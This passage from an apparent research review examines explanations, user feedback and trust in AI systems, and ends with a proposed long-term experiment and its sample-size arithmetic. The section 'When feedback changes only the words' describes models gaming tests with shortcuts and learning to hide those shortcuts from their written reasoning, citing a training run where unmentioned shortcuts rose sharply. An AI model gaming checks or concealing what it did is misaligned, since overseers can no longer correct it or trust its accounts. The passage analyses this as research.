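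It's harder to tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot's design, because the online study had no group with an ordinary chatbot. People with the full version also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those with no chatbot. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time and from having to think up ten questions. The test followed immediately, so it doesn't show whether the lesson lasted.

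The limits matter in practice because about 78% of the questions people typed went beyond what the explanation could show. Knowing what a chart leaves out ought to make people more careful about following the model, but that remains to be tested, as Xuan and colleagues didn't measure trust or reliance.

### Explanations that a language model writes

In the Explanation Navigator, a language model interprets the questions and phrases the replies, but separate programs calculate the explanations from the credit model. Most people who question an AI today instead ask a chatbot to explain its answer, and the same language model that gave the answer writes the explanation.

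In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities an explanation can have. It is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps people do what they are trying to do. Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations, but they write them the same way as any other text, so a convincing list of reasons may not be what produced the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer that follows, but it may still leave out something important.

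People question chatbots less often than one might hope. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and its competitors. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message responded to it. Users questioned 28.7% of these answers, either by checking them ("What is your source?") or by challenging them with an objection or correction, and carried on without questioning the rest.

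The rate varied widely around this average. In a tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were nearly three times as common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) as when they wanted help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because users have an immediate reason to complain when a program won't run.

Users who carry on may not trust the answer, since they may have looked it up elsewhere or not cared. The percentages are also approximate, because another language model did the sorting. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it found, but nobody measured how many it missed.

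Answers often give users little they can use to verify them. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, because in a small check only about two-thirds of the detected phrases were appeals to authority. Correcting for that still leaves about 16 appeals for every web address. The saved records may also be missing some sources that users saw on screen. Even so, a user who asks for evidence in the chat is relying on the same system that made the claim.

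### Evidence beside the explanation

People use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a study that Sun worked on and includes in the thesis, 208 people acted as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, they saw a language model's verdict and how certain the model was, and could open two source documents with a click. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw no further explanation, another read the model's reasons for the verdict, and a third read why the model was certain or uncertain.

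Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. This gap is much wider than in the loan experiment, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The explanations did not significantly change either figure. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

Explanations led people to read less. Of those who had one, 55–57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Reading less did no measurable harm, even though the explanations for wrong verdicts argued for those verdicts. But the documents were in the same window. In an earlier study, people were given links to outside sources and followed at least one only 22–28% of the time. Readers who don't open the sources depend much more on the explanation being honest.

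Warren and colleagues also report correlations between trust and reliance that can't all be right. The correlation is positive across all participants but negative within each of the three groups, even though the groups did not differ significantly in trust or reliance.

### When feedback changes only the words

In explanation correction for classifiers, the program uses the user's marks on an explanation to change which features affect the answer. Feedback on a language model's written explanation may not have this effect, because the model can learn to write a different explanation while still producing its answers as before.

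The problem is easy to see when developers train a model not to take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Let $s$ be the share of tasks on which the model takes a shortcut, and $m$ the share of those shortcuts that it mentions in its written reasoning. If each mention costs the model a penalty of $\lambda$, the average cost per task is

$$\lambda\, s\, m$$

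Training can reduce this by lowering $s$, which is what the developers want, or by lowering $m$. If shortcuts also earn the model a reward for finishing the task, lowering $m$ earns more because it avoids the penalty and keeps that reward. Suppose a model takes 40 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them. If it learns to mention only 10, the developers will see shortcuts fall by two-thirds, even though the model still takes 40.

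*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

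The case involved no users, so it doesn't show that ordinary complaints in a chat have the same effect. But training a model on users' ratings of its explanations would create much the same incentive, because users can only rate what they read. Someone has to examine the work itself to count the shortcuts a model doesn't mention, and few users can do that.

A separate tool that calculates explanations from the model's behaviour avoids this problem. If a chatbot sorts e-mails and says it ignores the sender's name, a tool can send it the same message under 20 different names and check whether the answer changes. LIME similarly deletes words and checks how the output changes. Neither test relies on the model's account of its reasons, so a model that still used names but had learned not to mention them would fail.

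Sun points out that these tools can miss the effect of words in combination when they score each word separately. For instance, when a model checks a claim against a document, its answer may depend on the same name appearing in both.

Some systems combine the two approaches. Warren and colleagues explained uncertainty with a method that first picks out the passages that affect the model's certainty, then has the language model describe them. One participant found some of the results "very contradictory and confused". The GPT-4 chatbot in the loan experiment also put calculated explanations into words. Its users had access to the same calculations as the dashboard group, but were less than half as likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong.

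## Why the three were seldom studied together

People in the loan experiment could question the AI for an hour but couldn't correct it. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants gave corrections, but their model didn't change while they were using it. In 2018, Teso and Kersting complained that machine learning researchers had neglected the link between interactivity, explanations and trust. They said that methods for explaining models left out interaction, that methods for interactive learning left out trust, and that user interface researchers had combined explanations with corrections only for simple models.

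### Explanations without interaction

In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) started with 289 papers on explanation and mapped the 12,412 papers that cited them. Two of the original papers sit close together on the map if later papers often cite both. The map showed that research on explanation in machine learning was "relatively isolated" from research in human-computer interaction. Machine-learning researchers mostly produced static explanations and tested them on standard datasets. Researchers working on recommender systems and smart homes put much more emphasis on trials with real users.

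Teso and Kersting were therefore largely right, but there was an exception in closely related work. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of LIME, non-experts changed a model by reading its explanations and picking out misleading words.

Researchers may have seldom studied the three together partly because they had forgotten earlier work. *Human-XAI Interaction*, a 2021 review by Chromik and Butz, traces the idea that a program should answer follow-up questions back to the era of expert systems, which followed hand-written rules. Abdul and colleagues found that the newer work on interpretable machine learning had few links to that research.

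Trust is also hard to study without participants, and most papers on explanation have none. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a large database and cites three smaller counts by other researchers.

| Papers on explainable AI | Number examined | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| From a 2017 workshop | 23 | 0 |
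| On reinforcement learning | 25 | 8 (32%) |
| From leading AI conferences | 300 | about 60 (20%) |
| From the 2025 database search | 18,254 | 128 (0.7%) |

The 0.7% figure is probably much too low. The search counted only papers whose title or abstract had a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". *Explanation User Interfaces*, a 2025 review by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, covered only interfaces for explanations and required a user study, yet it found 146 papers. Suh and colleagues reply to such doubts that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. The true figure may be closer to the 20% from the leading conferences, which is still a minority.

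Papers disagree about whether explanations have become more interactive since 2018. Cappuccio and colleagues counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones. But *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* described static explanations as predominant in 2023, as did *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles. The disagreement probably comes from the search terms. Cappuccio and colleagues looked for papers containing "interface" or a word beginning with "interact", which favours interactive systems.

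Even in the 68 papers Chromik and Butz reviewed, "interactive" mostly means that users can adjust an explanation, look at it from another angle or ask for more detail. Few of the systems let users change the model. Chromik and Butz sorted the papers by the main kind of interaction each one offered. Nine were about control, in which users steer the model towards the behaviour they want, and six were about users' expectations and attitudes, including trust. Each paper went into only one category, so the counts can't show how many dealt with both.

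Research on explanation no longer ignores interaction, but it still seems to pay little attention to interaction that changes the model, the kind Teso and Kersting were writing about.

### Interaction without trust

The second point was too sweeping even in 2018, and Teso and Kersting partly conceded this in the same paper. They noted that research on preference elicitation, in which a system asks people about their tastes, had used conversation to improve trust, though often with rudimentary learning methods. Recommender systems had also given users more control than active learning had. Users of PeerChooser, a film recommender from 2008, could change its suggestions by dragging genres closer to their own avatar or further away. According to Abdul and colleagues, trust was one of the main aims of research on explaining recommender systems.

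The charge seems fair for active and coactive learning, since learning curves don't measure an annotator's trust. Abdul and colleagues' map can't confirm this, because they built it from papers about explanation and it would therefore omit any paper on active learning that never mentioned explanation.

This criticism is out of date by 2026. Honeycutt, Ghai, Smith-Renner and their colleagues have all measured trust among people giving feedback to a model. Explanations are now the part more often missing from interactive systems. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 papers on systems that users knowingly and deliberately interact with. It classed 42 of the systems as opaque, 6 as partly explained and 6 as transparent. Users could not modify the AI at all in 28 of the papers, could modify it through feedback in 23, and could modify it directly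 in only 3.

Raees and colleagues also looked at 58 papers they had found by searching for "explainable AI", and rejected all of them because they offered users nothing beyond an explanation. The labels make the two fields look more separate than they are, since a paper that combines explanation with feedback can easily be filed under interactive machine learning, leaving explainable AI with no such papers. Teso and Kersting's paper, for example, is among the 54 and is filed under interactive machine learning.

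### Only for simple models

Teso and Kersting's third point was accurate at the time. EluciDebug, the e-mail sorter with a draggable bar for each word, used naive Bayes. Abdul and colleagues independently observed that researchers in human-computer interaction had shown the value of explanations with classical models such as naive Bayes and linear support vector machines, and urged them to try more complex models.

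Researchers have since developed more algorithms that combine explanations with feedback. Teso and colleagues list 22 in a 2022 overview, many of them for neural networks. Some let users correct a model's higher-level concepts instead of single pixels or words.

Experiments on trust have been slower to change. Honeycutt and colleagues chose naive Bayes for the text experiments they published in July 2026 because they wanted a basic model with flaws that people could correct. He, Naphade and Huang had people correct GPT-4o through its prompt, but didn't ask them whether they trusted it.

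The complaint has narrowed over the years. Teso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the two fields had "traditionally been explored separately", but described the link between interaction and trust only as "under-explored". In 2026 Honeycutt and colleagues cited many studies of feedback and trust, and complained instead that nobody had established why the results differed. Some reviews even cover the combination in a single industry, such as *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025). Few experiments yet vary explanations and feedback separately, measure trust, and use a model that actually learns.

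### What kept them apart

One likely cause is that machine learning and human-computer interaction reward different results. Abdul and colleagues found that the two fields measured different things when testing their systems, and Raees and colleagues describe a habit in AI research of proving a method's worth by outperforming its rivals. These habits plausibly discouraged combined studies, though this is an inference. A machine-learning researcher who spends months on a trust experiment may have no gain in accuracy to report, while a researcher in human-computer interaction can get a cleaner result from a model that never changes.

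Teso and colleagues say that many recent studies simulate their users, partly because user studies are hard to organise and partly because it takes extra engineering to make a system absorb feedback quickly. Correcting all 60,000 training pictures in Fashion-MNIST, the clothing dataset on which Teso and Kersting tested their corrections, would take a person 83 hours at five seconds each. A program can supply the correct answers instead, but it has no attitude towards the model, so a study that relies on one can't measure trust. Teso and Kersting had to add a separate questionnaire to measure it.

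The engineering problem may be getting easier, because people can correct a language model by rewriting its prompt and see the effect within minutes, without retraining it.

Another difficulty is that when a model learns from corrections, each participant ends up with a different system. Honeycutt and colleagues only pretended to update their model, citing this kind of problem. Earlier studies had found that people preferred systems they could control, but they may have done so only because their control improved the systems' performance.

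Suppose that giving feedback changes trust by $d$ points on a seven-point scale, and that each extra 10 percentage points of accuracy changes it by $e$. If the corrections raise accuracy by $g$ steps of 10 points, the total change is

$$d + e\,g$$

Suppose $d$ is $-0.3$, because correcting mistakes is annoying, and $e$ is 0.5. With a frozen model, $g$ is 0 and feedback lowers trust by 0.3. If the corrections improve accuracy by 10 points, $g$ is 1 and trust rises by 0.2. A psychologist who wants to isolate the effect of correcting needs the $-0.3$, while a company deciding whether to let customers correct its product needs the 0.2. Most experiments on feedback and trust have frozen the model, which is a sensible way to find $d$ but leaves the company's question unanswered.

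Researchers also measure trust differently. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked one question, while Honeycutt and colleagues averaged responses to three statements. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) added up the answers to a six-part questionnaire that included familiarity and a general inclination to trust. With explanations in the form of rules, the total rose from 56.4 to 59.9. Dividing such a change by the spread of scores puts it on a common scale with other studies, but a general inclination to trust is still not equivalent to an opinion about one classifier. These differences probably did little to stop anyone from running a combined experiment, but they make small experiments hard to pool, and pooling would be the cheapest way to get a large sample.

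Participants also spend very little time with these systems. In the first of Honeycutt and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people took about 11 minutes on average to review 90 photographs and answer the questions. The researchers wanted rounds long enough that people would have to estimate the system's accuracy rather than remember an exact count, but short enough to keep online workers' attention. Trust in a tool used at work has weeks to develop, and may be quite different once the novelty wears off.

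*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found higher reported trust with interactive counterfactuals than with static explanations, and suggested repeated sessions to see whether that trust lasts. Longer studies are possible. Chromik and Butz describe one that ran for several days and found that explanations improved people's chess, though this finding concerns performance rather than trust. Short sessions limit what we can learn from the existing experiments, but there's no direct evidence that they are why the three topics were seldom studied together.

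### Sixteen times as many people

Even a researcher who wanted to study all three together would need many participants, because an interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect. This is the case, for example, in a study with four groups of $n$ people, who get explanations, feedback, both or neither, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each group.

Each group's average trust has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the effect of explanations has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ among people who can give feedback, and the same among people who can't. The average effect, $D$, is half the sum of these two differences, and the interaction, $I$, is one minus the other. Their variances are

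$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(I) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

What matters for detecting an effect is its size divided by its standard error, which is the square root of the variance:

$$\frac{D\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} \quad \text{for the average effect}, \qquad \frac{I\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma} \quad \text{for the interaction}$$

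If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, then $I = D/2$ and the ratio for the interaction becomes $D\sqrt{n}/(4\sigma)$. This is a quarter of the ratio for the average effect, because the interaction is half as big and its noise is twice as big. The ratio grows with the square root of $n$, so matching the ratio for the average effect takes 16 times as many people.

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the true effect is about 2.8 times its standard error. For an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations, this requires four groups of 49 people, or 196 in all. The number needed to detect the interaction depends on its form.

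| Effect of explanations without feedback | Effect with feedback | Average effect | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 784 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 196 |

The factor of 16 therefore applies when feedback makes explanations moderately more effective, as in the top row. If explanations work only for people who can give feedback, as in the bottom row, the interaction is no harder to detect than the average effect. With Smith-Renner and colleagues' better model, explanations lowered the share of people who trusted the model by 17 percentage points among those who gave no feedback and raised it by 20 among those who typed in words as feedback. Experiments with groups of 30 can detect a reversal that large. But small experiments detect an interaction mainly when chance has exaggerated it, so the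 true reversal may well be smaller.

That this cost actually put researchers off is again an inference.

### A model that learns, over several weeks

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports an experiment that comes fairly close to filling this gap. Participants trained an agent to collect coloured balls while avoiding lava in a simple grid game. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and marked moves they would have made differently. The program then searched a small bank of ready-trained strategies and proposed the one that agreed best with all their corrections so far.

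Most participants watched the agent play with its old and new strategies side by side before accepting or rejecting the change. Some saw this on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two scores differed most. A control group only read that the agent had changed, and had to accept the change. At the end, everyone chose whether to play for a cash bonus themselves or have the agent play.

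People who saw the board with the biggest difference were better at telling whether an update had helped or harmed the agent, which counteracted a tendency to assume that feedback always improves it. The comparison with the control group is less clear, because that group had neither a demonstration nor a choice. The experiment can't show how feedback affects trust, because everyone gave feedback, or whether the effect lasts, because there was only one session.

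Its bank of strategies is still a useful idea. The agent really changes in response to the user, but only into one of a few versions that the researchers have already tested, so they know how good each one is and can include some that are worse than the original.

A fuller experiment could use the sports e-mails and three kinds of participant. Teachers would correct a model that learns from their feedback. Each teacher would have a partner who receives the same sequence of models but gives no feedback. The remaining participants would use a model that never changes. Half of each kind would see explanations, which makes six groups.

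| Comparison | What it measures | In the formula above |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers and partners | Giving feedback | $d$ |
| Partners and people with a fixed model | Having a better model | $e\,g$ |
| Teachers and people with a fixed model | Both together | $d + e\,g$ |

Psychologists call this kind of pairing a yoked control. It would answer both the psychologist's question and the company's. Researchers would not have to pretend that a frozen model was learning, because they could truthfully tell the partners that the model was learning from someone else. The task needs answers that everyone agrees on, as with hockey and baseball. If the teacher were training a music recommender, the partner would receive updates suited to another person's taste.

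Explanations might also help teachers give better corrections, so people who see explanations would end up with better models too. Choosing every update from a small bank would keep the difference in model quality within known limits.

In each session, participants would judge 20 e-mails, first alone and then with the model's answer, for an accuracy bonus. The researchers would include a few e-mails that the model got wrong, so that they could count separately how often people followed right and wrong answers. Participants would also decide whether to let the model sort another batch unsupervised. They would then answer the same short set of trust questions each time, including one about whether they could correct the model if it went wrong. Halfway through the study, one update would make the model worse, and trust should then fall if it is well calibrated.

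Six weekly sessions would give trust some time to develop. The first would be the same for everyone, with no explanations or feedback, to record how much each person trusted the model at the start. Having this record would also save money, because the study would need fewer people. If starting and final trust have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for starting trust removes $0.7^2$, or 49%, of the variance in the final scores. Detecting the small interaction in the top row of the earlier table would then take about 400 people per group instead of 784.

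But if 10% of participants drop out before each of the five later sessions, only 59% will finish, so ending with six groups of 400 would mean recruiting roughly 4,000 people. About 1,000 would be enough to detect only a reversal like the one in the middle row. Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people to check emissions figures, so either number is possible, though their study was much simpler to run.

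The people who stop using the model may be the ones who trust it least. Average trust would then seem to grow from week to week even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers would need to compare the starting trust scores of those who stopped and those who continued, and keep paying those who stopped to answer the trust questions.
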